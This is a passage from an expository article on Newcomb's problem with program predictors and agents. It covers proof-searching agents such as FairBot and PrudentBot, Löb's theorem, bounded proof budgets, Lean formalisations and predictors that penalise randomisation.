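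No budget is large enough for the third cooperator, which one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent. It is an idealised agent, because a computer would have to check infinitely many proofs for contradictions before it could one-box. Barasz and colleagues treat such agents as formulas of arithmetic, which cooperate if the formula is true and defect if it is false. They mention in passing that it is easy to build one whose action is undecidable, by tying it to a statement about consistency. Here the formula is Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent. It is true if PA is sound, so the agent one-boxes.

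PA cannot prove that this agent one-boxes, because doing so would amount to proving Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. In the version that Saitou and Noguchi give, a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if a computer can recognise its axioms and it is stronger than IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with a restricted form of induction. PA meets these conditions.

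Levine notes that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's. Let X be the false statement 0 = 1. The statement "if X is provable, then X" means that 0 = 1 is not provable, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it also proves 0 = 1, in which case it is inconsistent.

PA cannot prove that the agent two-boxes either, because that is false and PA is sound, so a search for a proof of either choice would find nothing. The predictor could switch to PA+1, which is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent, and prove that the agent one-boxes. But the new predictor would miss an agent that one-boxes if and only if PA+1 is consistent, for the same reason. A crude list of approved texts could include both agents, because a person who believes that these systems are consistent can approve them without a proof in PA.

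### Cooperators whose status is unknown

The consistency agent has a finite counterpart that a computer could in principle run. It searches all proofs of up to n symbols for a contradiction and one-boxes if it finds none. For any given n, PA can prove that this program one-boxes, since the search is a finite check, but the proof may be too long for the predictor to find. Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound, due to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, of nᶜ symbols for some fixed c greater than 0. As far as they know, it is an open question whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If it is open, nobody can say whether a predictor limited to proofs of about n symbols would fill the box for this program.

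The same problem affects CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every opponent except one whose code is exactly that of CUPOD. It searches for a proof that the opponent's code is CUPOD's. When the opponent is DUPOC, that statement is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates, whatever its budget. But DUPOC must prove, within its own budget of k symbols, that a search with the same budget fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if such a proof fits, their system can also prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about that length. They therefore leave the outcome open. In most of their analysis they assume that the proof does not fit, so DUPOC defects, and they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

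### Proofs checked in Lean

Arguments about programs that search for proofs about other programs are easy to get wrong, and several researchers have written them out in Lean, where a small core program called the kernel checks each step. Saitou and Noguchi did this for both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Berns (2026) did it for agents from Barasz and colleagues that search for proofs with no limit on length. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns's version therefore doesn't include proof lengths, and it also can't run the programs.

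Duclaux and colleagues built on Saitou and Noguchi's library and added limits on proof length, measured in symbols. Their main collection has eight programs, which make 36 pairings when each program is also paired with itself. For large enough limits, they settled 34 of these, and the other two depend on the open question about consistency proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the author of a proof, because the kernel checks it. Readers still have to trust the underlying library and ten definitions that state what the theorems are about.

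*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) presents a smaller formalisation, covering nine programs with limited proof searches. People proved all 45 outcomes by hand. An automated system then proved 40 of them again on its own, which gives some idea of how well machines can find such proofs without exhaustive search.

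## Predictors that reward only deterministic programs

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he added in a note that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the chooser will consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin or going by the colour of the next object they happen to see. He repeated the condition in 1974, in a contribution to Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, this time applying it to any choice based on "some random event".

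The clause closes a gap in the rules, which otherwise cover only choosers who will take one box and choosers who will take both. Someone who decides by coin toss is neither until the coin lands, and if the predictor cannot foresee the toss, either prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong. Programs that can draw random numbers create the same gap.

### Expected winnings of an agent that randomises

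Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and f the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. Suppose that the predictor knows p but not how the agent's random draw will turn out. The agent takes the opaque box in either case and adds the open one with probability 1 − p, so its average winnings in dollars are

1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − p).

Nozick's clause amounts to filling the box only if p = 1, which can be called the strict rule. An agent with p = 1 gets $1,000,000. Any other agent gets $1,000(1 − p), which is at most $1,000.

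A more lenient predictor could fill the box if the agent is at least as likely to one-box as to two-box (p ≥ 1/2). The agent then does best at p = 1/2, the lowest value that keeps the box full. It averages $1,000,500, which is more than it could get by one-boxing for certain. If the predictor instead required p to be greater than 1/2, there would be no best choice, because some smaller p would always do slightly better. For example, p = 0.51 is worth $1,000,490, but p = 0.501 is worth $1,000,499. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can happen whenever the outcome jumps as the agent's probabilities change. If the outcome varies continuously, a best policy always exists.

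The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a rule without a jump. In Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the predictor fills the box with probability p, the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. The average is then

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1. Aaronson wanted to show that flipping a coin is no escape from the puzzle.

| Probability of one-boxing | Fill only if p = 1 | Fill if p ≥ 1/2 | Fill with probability p |
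|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $1,000,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.99 | $10 | $1,000,010 | $990,010 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neal observes that evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 under Aaronson's rule and causal decision theory recommends p = 0, so the two theories still disagree. However, the predictor may no longer be accurate. If an agent has p = 1/2, the prediction and the act are like two separate coin tosses, and they match half the time.

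Bell and colleagues use the same rule, with smaller prizes, to study programs that learn from experience how much each act pays. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying both acts, any policy it settles on must choose only the acts that pay most given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays more than one-boxing at every fixed p. The learner can therefore settle only on two-boxing, although always one-boxing would earn more.

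So far the predictor has known p exactly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give it an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1 and let it forecast one-boxing with probability

f = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

With α = 1 this is Aaronson's rule, and with α = 0.5 the predictor guesses at random. Average winnings become

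1,000,000(1 − α) + 1,000 + p × [1,000,000(2α − 1) − 1,000].

The bracket is positive when α > 0.5005, the usual threshold. Above the threshold the best p is 1, below it the best p is 0, and at it every p does equally well, so randomising never beats the better of the two pure choices. Aryal and colleagues use prizes of $1 and $10, which put the threshold at 0.55. They gave their program the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and in simulations it switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at that threshold. The experiment checks that their software finds the right p, but it doesn't test whether an agent could learn the rule by itself.

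### Programs that err once in a billion runs

Under the strict rule, the predictor leaves the box empty if the program has any chance of two-boxing, however small. Suppose a program draws thirty random bits and one-boxes unless all of them are 0, which happens about once in a billion runs. Its average winnings are about a millionth of a dollar, instead of the $1,000,000 it would win by always one-boxing. Under Aaronson's rule, the same chance of two-boxing reduces its average winnings by about a tenth of a cent. If the strict rule also counted hardware faults, probably no physical computer would qualify.

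The predictor also cannot apply the strict rule by watching the agent run, because it needs a proof to be certain that p = 1. Bell and colleagues note that extracting exact probabilities from source code may not be feasible, but a predictor can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly. One run with fresh random numbers is enough for Aaronson's rule, since the predictor can copy the result. For the strict rule, even a million runs would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the thirty-bit flaw.

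The predictor could instead require a proof that p is at least some threshold θ, say 0.99. Oesterheld uses this kind of test in a version of PrudentBot, a program from Barasz and colleagues that is designed to defect against opponents that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. The ε-grounded Fair Bot fails the second test because with probability ε it cooperates regardless of its opponent. Oesterheld's version therefore requires only a proof that the opponent defects against the defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate as long as θ ≤ 1 − ε. If ε = 0.01, for example, they cooperate with a threshold of 0.99 but not with a threshold of 1.

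PA deals with numbers and has no notion of chance, so a proof about a probability needs some preparation. Oesterheld treats a random program as a deterministic one that receives an endless string of random bits, b, as an extra input. Here is an agent in that form:

```
def A(b):
    if b[0:7] == "0000000":
        return 2
    return 1
```

The first seven bits have 128 possible values, all equally likely, and the agent one-boxes on 127 of them. Proving that p ≥ 0.99 means proving that A(b) = 1 for at least 127 of the 128 values, and each case is an ordinary statement about a deterministic program. Checking the cases one by one would take twice as much work for every additional bit, but here a single argument covers all 127, because the test fails and the agent returns 1 if any of the seven bits is 1.

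A threshold below 1 also lets the predictor reward some programs that might run forever. For example, an agent might draw random bits until it gets a 1 and then one-box. It one-boxes with probability 1, but it never answers if every bit is 0, so the predictor cannot prove that it one-boxes on every string. The predictor can still prove that p ≥ 0.99 by checking only the first seven bits, because the agent one-boxes within those bits unless all seven are 0.

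The agent does best with p = θ, if it provably meets the threshold. Its average winnings are then 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − θ), or $1,000,010 for θ = 0.99. An agent that draws seven random bits can't set p to exactly 0.99, so the lowest value it can use is 127/128, for average winnings of $1,000,007.81.

These sums are trivial next to the million, but the same temptation can prevent cooperation when the other party has something to lose. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender, Alice, and a borrower, Bob, who acts through a robot. If Alice lends $100,000 and the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. For a fee, Alice can learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will actually do. Once she has paid, she will lend to any robot that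 cooperates with probability at least 5/6, her break-even point. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a more reliable robot, so Alice only breaks even on the loan and can't recover the fee. She stops paying for the analysis, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend.

Alice can't insist on 99% cooperation, because she decides after seeing the robot, and by then 5/6 is enough for her to lend. A predictor avoids this problem if θ is written into its code. Kovařík and colleagues find that Alice can do better if she can also offer a safer loan with a smaller profit. A robot that cooperates less than about 88% of the time then gets only the safer loan, which is worth less to Bob. This gives Bob a reason to keep the robot's cooperation above 88%, and both of them can profit if the fee is low enough.

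### Deterministic and provable are different properties

Requiring determinism excludes different programs than requiring proof does. Assuming PA is consistent, the four agents below always one-box, but they differ in whether they draw random numbers and whether PA can prove that they one-box. The strict predictor in the table always knows p, regardless of how it learns it.

| Agent | Random numbers? | Provable in PA? | Fill only if p = 1 | Fill only if there is a proof |
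|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes at once | No | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes if and only if PA is consistent | No | No | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flips a coin, then one-boxes whatever it shows | Yes | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Flips a coin; one-boxes on heads, and on tails if and only if PA is consistent | Yes | No | $1,000,000 | $0 |

"Does not randomise" can mean that a program never uses chance or that chance never affects its choice. The agent that flips a coin and ignores it meets only the second condition. Under Nozick's wording, which concerns choices *based on* a random event, it still keeps the million. A cruder predictor might empty the box for any program whose code asks for a random number. That check is easy, but it would cost the last two agents $1,000,000 each for a coin toss that makes no difference. By Rice's theorem, no checker can tell for every program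 whether its random numbers affect its choice.

The ε-grounded Fair Bot is a less artificial example of a provable cooperator that randomizes. Oesterheld proves that it and DUPOC cooperate with each other. The Fair Bot randomly either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's action, and it cooperates in both cases.

In his contribution to Gardner's column, Nozick made the related point that determinism does not entail predictability, even in principle, because the laws that fix events might not be computable. The consistency agent in the second row follows a rule of this kind, since no computer could finish running it.

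### Pseudo-random and physical randomness

Most "random" numbers in computing come from a *pseudo-random generator*, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks patternless. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. An agent that one-boxes if the first number is even seems to choose at random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. But if the seed is in the source code, the predictor can do the same calculation, get 6, and prove that the agent one-boxes.

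Neal's human equivalent is a participant who takes one box if the digits of their phone number have an even sum. Few people know whether this sum is even, so the result feels random to them, but a predictor that could simulate their thoughts in detail would foresee it.

If the seed arrives after the prediction, from the clock or from a physical process such as radioactive decay, the predictor can still work out the odds from the source code, but not the outcome. Neal notes that running a copy of the program gives an exact prediction only if the copy has the same artificial surroundings and the program receives nothing from outside, such as a video feed. The no-cloning theorem also prevents a predictor from duplicating an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Aaronson replied to this worry in the comments under his post that his predictor needs only the probabilities of the various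 choices, although he conceded that the theorem might also be an obstacle to learning the state of someone's brain.

It also matters whether the program or the programmer does the randomising. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with probability 1/3. An opponent who can predict its random numbers wins every game, while one who learns only the probabilities gains no advantage. But if Bob picks at random among three robots, each with its own fixed move, either opponent can learn the move by analysing the chosen robot. Similarly, a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether to submit a one-boxer or a two-boxer still submits a deterministic program, and the predictor can treat it as one.

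### Whether the ban is justified

Neal calls the ban on randomising "unmotivated" and compares it to a rule that empties the box for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. People use random strategies in ordinary games, and in some problems only random strategies work. Bell and colleagues discuss *Death in Damascus*, in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects the traveller to be. If Death copies the traveller's probabilities, a traveller who is certain to choose one city dies, while one who tosses a fair coin survives half the time.

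Neal accepts that unpredictable choices disturb the standard problem. Suppose half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart forecasts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the forecast was one-boxing and that the million is in the box. For this person, the forecast is certain to be right if the random draw results in one-boxing and certain to be wrong if it results in two-boxing. One-boxing is then no longer evidence about what is in the box, so evidential decision theory has no reason to recommend it. Neal suggests a weaker requirement, that before the draw participants should expect the predictor to be right with the stated probability. The example satisfies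 this requirement.

He also describes a case in which randomising pays. A predictor that can simulate a participant only imperfectly runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If the participant and all three simulations one-box independently with probability p, the box is full with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and average winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). The maximum is at p ≈ 0.99983, where the average exceeds $1,000,000 by eight cents. Neal shows that participants who do not know whether they are real or simulated would arrive at the same p and have no reason to move away from it.

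Neal's argument is about principle, so a gain of eight cents is enough for it, and the gain grows with the number of simulations. With 101 simulations, an agent that one-boxes four times in five almost always one-boxes in most of them, and it averages about $1,000,200. With still more, the best probability p of one-boxing approaches 1/2 and the gain approaches $500, the same values as when the predictor fills the box if p ≥ 1/2. A deterministic program can't gain this way, because its simulations all agree.

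However, the comparison with logarithms overlooks that an agent remains predictable when it uses logarithms but not when it acts on an unpredictable coin. If an agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor without access to the random draw is right with probability at most p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A predictor that is never wrong therefore needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If a version of the problem stipulates perfect prediction, as Slepnev's program does, the ban follows from that stipulation. This defence is much weaker for Neal's own scenarios, which have fallible predictors.

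A predictor with access to the agent's random bits does not need the ban. It runs the agent on the same bits, so the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. Average winnings are 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), as under Aaronson's rule, but the agent can now get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, never $0 or $1,001,000. Shared bits also matter in games between programs that simulate one another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that if all the programs have access to the same random bits, they can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. Without shared bits, they can sustain only some of these outcomes.

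A predictor without the bits has a reason to penalise randomising, since otherwise an agent can collect the million and sometimes the thousand as well. But the strict rule goes much further than it needs to. Randomising brings no gain as long as 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − p) is at most 1,000,000, that is, as long as

f ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/1,000.

For an agent that tosses a fair coin, the predictor would only have to lower the probability of filling the box from 1 to 0.9995.

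## When agent and predictor each wait for proof about the other

An agent that can read the predictor's code might want a guarantee before it gives up the $1,000 in the open box. It could one-box only if it can prove that the opaque box is full, and otherwise take both boxes. If the predictor follows the proof rule, each program then looks for a proof about the other:

```
def predictor():
    return "fill" if provable("A() == 1") else "empty"

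def A():
    return 1 if provable("predictor() == 'fill'") else 2
```

`provable(s)` is True if PA proves s, for now with no limit on the length of the proof. Let A stand for the statement that the agent one-boxes, and F for the statement that the predictor fills the opaque box. With ↔ for "if and only if", the code amounts to two equivalences:

F ↔ □A

A ↔ □F

The two programs seem stuck, because each needs a proof about the other and neither has an instruction to go first. If both searches failed, the box would be empty and the agent would take both boxes for $1,000. If both succeeded, the agent would get $1,000,000. Both outcomes are consistent with the code. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this problem. All of them either expected both searches to fail or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs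 will cooperate because it would be better for them.

But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that PA proves A, so both searches succeed.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □X → X ("if X is provable, then X is true"), then PA proves X. This is surprising because □X → X looks harmless for any X. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. PA can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" only if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis itself.

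The proof uses a sentence about its own provability. Because PA can code sentences as numbers, one can construct a sentence L for which PA proves

L ↔ (□L → X).

In words, L is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X". The proof also needs three facts about provability. First, if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, PA proves this fact about itself, so it proves □Y → □□Y for every Y. Third, PA proves that proofs can be chained, so □Z follows in PA from □(Y → Z) and □Y.

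Now assume that PA proves □X → X. It can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, then so is □L → X, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable as well.
3. Chaining these two proofs gives a proof of X. So □L → □X.
4. By assumption, □X → X. So □L → X.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
6. Since PA has proved L, it also proves □L, and line 4 then gives X.

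### How the agent gets the million

For the agent and the predictor, X is the statement A ∧ F, where ∧ means "and". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → F, from the predictor's code.
2. □F → A, from the agent's code.
3. □(A ∧ F) → (□A ∧ □F), because a proof of "A and F" gives a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ F) → (A ∧ F), from the first three lines.
5. A ∧ F, by Löb's theorem.

So PA has a finite proof that the agent one-boxes and the box is full. Each program finds the proof it is searching for, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

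Barasz and colleagues give this argument for the Prisoner's Dilemma and credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The predictor and the agent are both their FairBot. The argument uses only what each program would do if a certain proof existed, so it avoids the endless regress of tracing one program's proof search inside the other's.

The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find a proof. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless it proves that the agent will two-box, and the agent one-boxes unless it proves that the box is empty. If they found a proof that the box is empty and the agent two-boxes, the predictor would leave the box empty and the agent would two-box. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. This is worse for both programs than the outcome when each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Duclaux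 and colleagues confirm that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if their budgets are large enough.

### Which programs FairBot cooperates with

Like any predictor that follows the proof rule with a sound proof system, FairBot never pays a two-boxer. Unlike CliqueBot, it doesn't require the agent to be a copy of itself. The derivation above relies only on the first two lines, which describe what the programs do, so the agent could be written in a different programming language.

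The two programs could use different proof systems, provided that both systems can prove everything PA can and PA can verify this. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but PA's proof of mutual cooperation is valid in both, so the programs cooperate.

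However, the second system is unsound, so an agent can exploit a predictor that uses it. For example, an idealised agent might one-box if and only if PA is inconsistent. The predictor proves that this agent one-boxes, so it fills the box. But PA is consistent, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

An agent that isn't a FairBot can also get the million. Suppose the agent runs the predictor's search and then does whatever the predictor forecast, so that A ↔ F. A predictor that simulates this agent with a step limit leaves the box empty, as an earlier section showed. Under the proof rule, however, □A implies F and F implies A, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, and the agent gets the million. The same argument underlies Oesterheld's result that DUPOC cooperates with his ε-grounded Fair Bot.

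This also answers lackofcheese's question about agents that do whatever the predictor predicts. As lackofcheese suspected, the result depends on the predictor's search. If the predictor fills the box unless it proves that the agent will two-box, then a proof of two-boxing would make the copying agent two-box. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent can also look for a proof about its own choice. Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". In Newcomb's problem, it one-boxes if it can prove "if I one-box, the box is full", which is easier to prove than "the box is full". It gets the million from FairBot, again by Löb's theorem. If PA proved that CIMCIC one-boxes, PA would also prove that the predictor fills the box. That implies the statement CIMCIC is looking for, so CIMCIC would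 one-box.

A similar-looking rule has the opposite effect. DIMCID two-boxes if it can prove "if I one-box, the box is empty". Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough budget it always two-boxes, whatever the predictor does. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID two-boxes. Then "if I one-box, the box is empty" is provable too, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and so DIMCID two-boxes. This shows that DIMCID two-boxes if there is a proof that it does, and Löb's theorem turns that conditional into a proof that it two-boxes. DIMCID therefore takes both boxes even if the opaque one is certain to be full, although Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

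### An agent that takes both boxes if it can prove that the opaque one is full

The FairBot agent leaves $1,000 behind even though it has proved that the other box contains the million. Critch discusses two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither answer can affect the other, so from a purely causal viewpoint each program has a reason to print "defect". He replies that this reasoning is misplaced, because no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it.

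The contrary agent is an attempt to get the extra $1,000 anyway. It takes both boxes if and only if it can prove that the opaque box is full:

```
def A():
    return 2 if provable("predictor() == 'fill'") else 1
```

Now A ↔ ¬□F, while the predictor still follows F ↔ □A. Without a limit on proof length, both programs are idealised, like the earlier agent that one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent. The outcome follows in three steps:

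1. Suppose PA proved that the agent one-boxes. The predictor would find the proof and fill the box. The record of this successful search would prove that the box is full, so the agent would find a proof of that and take both boxes. PA would then have proved a false statement, which is impossible because PA is sound. So PA does not prove A.
2. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty.
3. Since F is false, PA does not prove F. The agent's search fails, so it one-boxes.

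The agent one-boxes, PA cannot prove that it does, and it gets $0.

One can also work out how strong a proof system must be to prove that this agent one-boxes. Barasz and colleagues use a sequence of systems in which PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The contrary agent one-boxes if and only if PA+1 is consistent. If we assume this to check it, the predictor fills the box if PA proves that PA+1 is consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem happens only if PA is inconsistent. The agent takes both boxes if PA proves that the box is full, which now means that PA proves its own inconsistency. This happens exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent, which matches the assumption. Barasz and colleagues prove that equations of this kind have only one solution, up to equivalence provable in PA, so no other solution is possible. Hence neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that the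 agent one-boxes, but PA+2 can.

Switching to PA+2 would not help the predictor, because the agent would then reason about the new predictor. If the new predictor found a proof and filled the box, the agent could again verify this in PA from the record of the search, and would take both boxes. So every sound predictor that requires a proof leaves the box empty for a contrary agent with unlimited search.

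### Limited proof budgets

Suppose first that the agent and the predictor are both FairBots, and that each searches proofs of up to k symbols. If k is too small, both searches fail and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000. Critch proves that both searches succeed when k is above some threshold.

He does so with a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement that mentions the number k, here "with budgets of k, the agent one-boxes and the box is full". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k at once, that

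□f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is the limit on proof length. Then, if f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

The proof follows the same steps as before but also counts symbols. Deriving Z from a proof of Y → Z and a proof of Y adds a fixed number of symbols to their combined length. If a statement has a proof of length N that covers every k, then its instance for a particular k has a proof of length at most C + 2N + lg k, where C is a constant and lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Proving that a proof of length a exists takes up to E(a) symbols, where the function E depends on the proof system.

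So the main part of the argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular budget mostly means writing that budget down. Even a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols takes only 333 binary digits to write. As long as E does not grow too fast, the proof will fit within the budget k once k is large enough. This requires compact notation. If the system could write k only as a string of k symbols, even the statement that the agent one-boxes would exceed the budget, because the agent's code contains k.

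Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(a) to be roughly proportional to a in practical systems. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for their system and show that it is enough. This step takes up 96,000 lines, more than half of their Lean code.

Nobody seems to know how large k has to be. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists but do not compute it, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. As a first step, he suggests tabulating the smallest k at which two simple agents cooperate in a weak proof system. Without such a value, we can't tell whether a predictor with a budget of, say, a million symbols would fill the box for a FairBot agent.

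The two programs may also have different budgets, but both must be large enough, because a FairBot agent with a tiny budget always two-boxes. The predictor's budget must also allow for the length of the agent's code, since a proof about the agent has to identify it. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, no proof is shorter than the statement it proves, so a predictor with a fixed budget cannot verify an agent if naming its code takes more symbols than the budget allows.

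In Critch's solution, the predictor and the agent each search for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where k is the searcher's own budget and G(ℓ) is an allowance based on the length ℓ of the other program's code. If G grows fast enough, a single threshold guarantees that the programs cooperate whenever both budgets exceed it, however far apart the budgets are. If E(a) is proportional to a, his conditions allow G(ℓ) = 7ℓ². An agent with 1,000 symbols of code would then add 7 million symbols to the predictor's budget.

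The contrary agent's payoff depends on how its budget compares with the predictor's. The agent always one-boxes, because it would take both boxes only after proving that the box was full, and a sound predictor never fills the box for a two-boxer. But the predictor can't always prove that the agent will one-box. If the agent has a budget of only ten symbols, its search fails because no relevant proof is that short. A predictor with a reasonable budget can easily prove this, so the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent's budget is large enough to verify any proof the predictor might find, the argument from the unlimited case applies and the agent gets $0.

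### An agent that trusts by default

The next agent one-boxes unless it can prove that the box is empty:

```
def A():
    return 2 if proof_search(k, "predictor() == 'empty'") else 1
```

The agent is CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the predictor defects. The predictor is DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that the agent cooperates. Both search for proofs up to the same limit k. Critch, Dennis and Russell left the outcome of this pairing as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system in 2026, showing that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k. In Newcomb's problem, this means the agent one-boxes, finds the box empty and gets $0.

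The proof works by swapping the two actions. The system of Duclaux and colleagues consists of PA with a constant for "cooperate", a constant for "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two constants throughout any proof in this system keeps the logical steps valid and leaves the axioms of PA unchanged, because they do not mention the constants. The extra axiom becomes its mirror image, which the system also contains. The result is a proof of the swapped statement with exactly as many symbols as the original. A search for a statement therefore succeeds if and only if a search for the swapped statement succeeds with the same budget.

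This is why swapping the actions in both programs also swaps the outcome, as in the earlier example with ten-character budgets. Here the swap only exchanges DUPOC and CUPOD, so the same two programs are still playing each other. CUPOD must therefore do the opposite of what DUPOC does. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The theorem does not require a "large enough k" because its proof does not need to estimate the length of any proof in the system. But it does need the system to treat the two actions alike. If the system encoded "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 2, for instance, swapping the actions in a proof might make it longer or invalid, so the theorem would not automatically carry over.

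The agent one-boxes only because it finds no proof that the box is empty, and the box is empty only because the predictor finds no proof that the agent one-boxes. Increasing both search budgets together does not help.

The result is the same with unlimited searches in PA, and the reason is easier to see. The trusting agent is equivalent to the agent that one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent, so the predictor fills the box only if PA proves its own consistency, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. The agent two-boxes only if PA proves that the box is empty, which would also amount to PA proving its own consistency.

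Unlike the contrary agent, the trusting agent benefits if the predictor switches to PA+1. It would two-box only if PA proved that the new predictor's search fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a PA proof that the search fails would also prove that PA is consistent. PA has no such proof unless it is inconsistent, and PA+1 includes the consistency of PA as an axiom. The new predictor can therefore prove that the agent one-boxes, and it fills the box. With limited budgets, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, the predictor cannot move to a stronger system, only to a larger budget. That budget would have to be large enough to prove that the agent's whole search fails.

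### PrudentBot as the predictor

FairBot fills the box for an agent whose only instruction is to one-box. PrudentBot does not. To put its two tests in Newcomb's terms, let the agent take the predictor's code as input, so that A(P) is its choice when it faces predictor P, and let Empty be a predictor that always leaves the box empty. PrudentBot fills the box if and only if

- PA proves A(PrudentBot) = 1, and
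- PA+1 proves A(Empty) = 2.

The unconditional one-boxer fails the second test because it one-boxes even when the box is certain to be empty. It gets $0 from PrudentBot, although its one-boxing is trivial to prove. To earn the million, an agent has to take the predictor into account and two-box if one-boxing would bring nothing.

The FairBot agent passes both tests. Facing Empty, it looks for a proof that the box is full, finds none and takes both boxes. PA cannot prove this, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the box is full. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that the agent two-boxes against Empty. PA proves that PA+1 proves this, so within PA the second test is provably passed and PrudentBot's rule reduces to F ↔ □A. The earlier derivation then gives A ∧ F.

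With unlimited searches, and with the agents searching in PA, the payoffs are:

| Agent | FairBot as predictor | PrudentBot as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One-boxes only if it proves the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes unless it proves the box is empty | $0 | $0 |
| One-boxes unless it proves the box is full | $0 | $0 |
| Always two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

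Barasz and colleagues show that something like the question about a second predictor is necessary. Suppose a predictor goes only by what PA can prove about the agent's choice in the actual game. If it provably fills the box for the FairBot agent, it must also fill the box for the unconditional one-boxer, because PA proves that both one-box.

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with unconditional cooperators a flaw. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, PrudentBot gets 5 points against such a program and FairBot gets only 3. To the objection that exploiting these programs is unkind, they reply with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so one can describe it as a player that always cooperates. Yet nobody feels obliged to infect friends in return. They add that one might well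 negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behavior.

This defense is weaker in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gains nothing by keeping the million. PrudentBot's rule does give programmers a reason to write agents that read the predictor's code, and such agents get $1,000 instead of $0 against Empty. But their behavior is harder to verify than a single-instruction program's.

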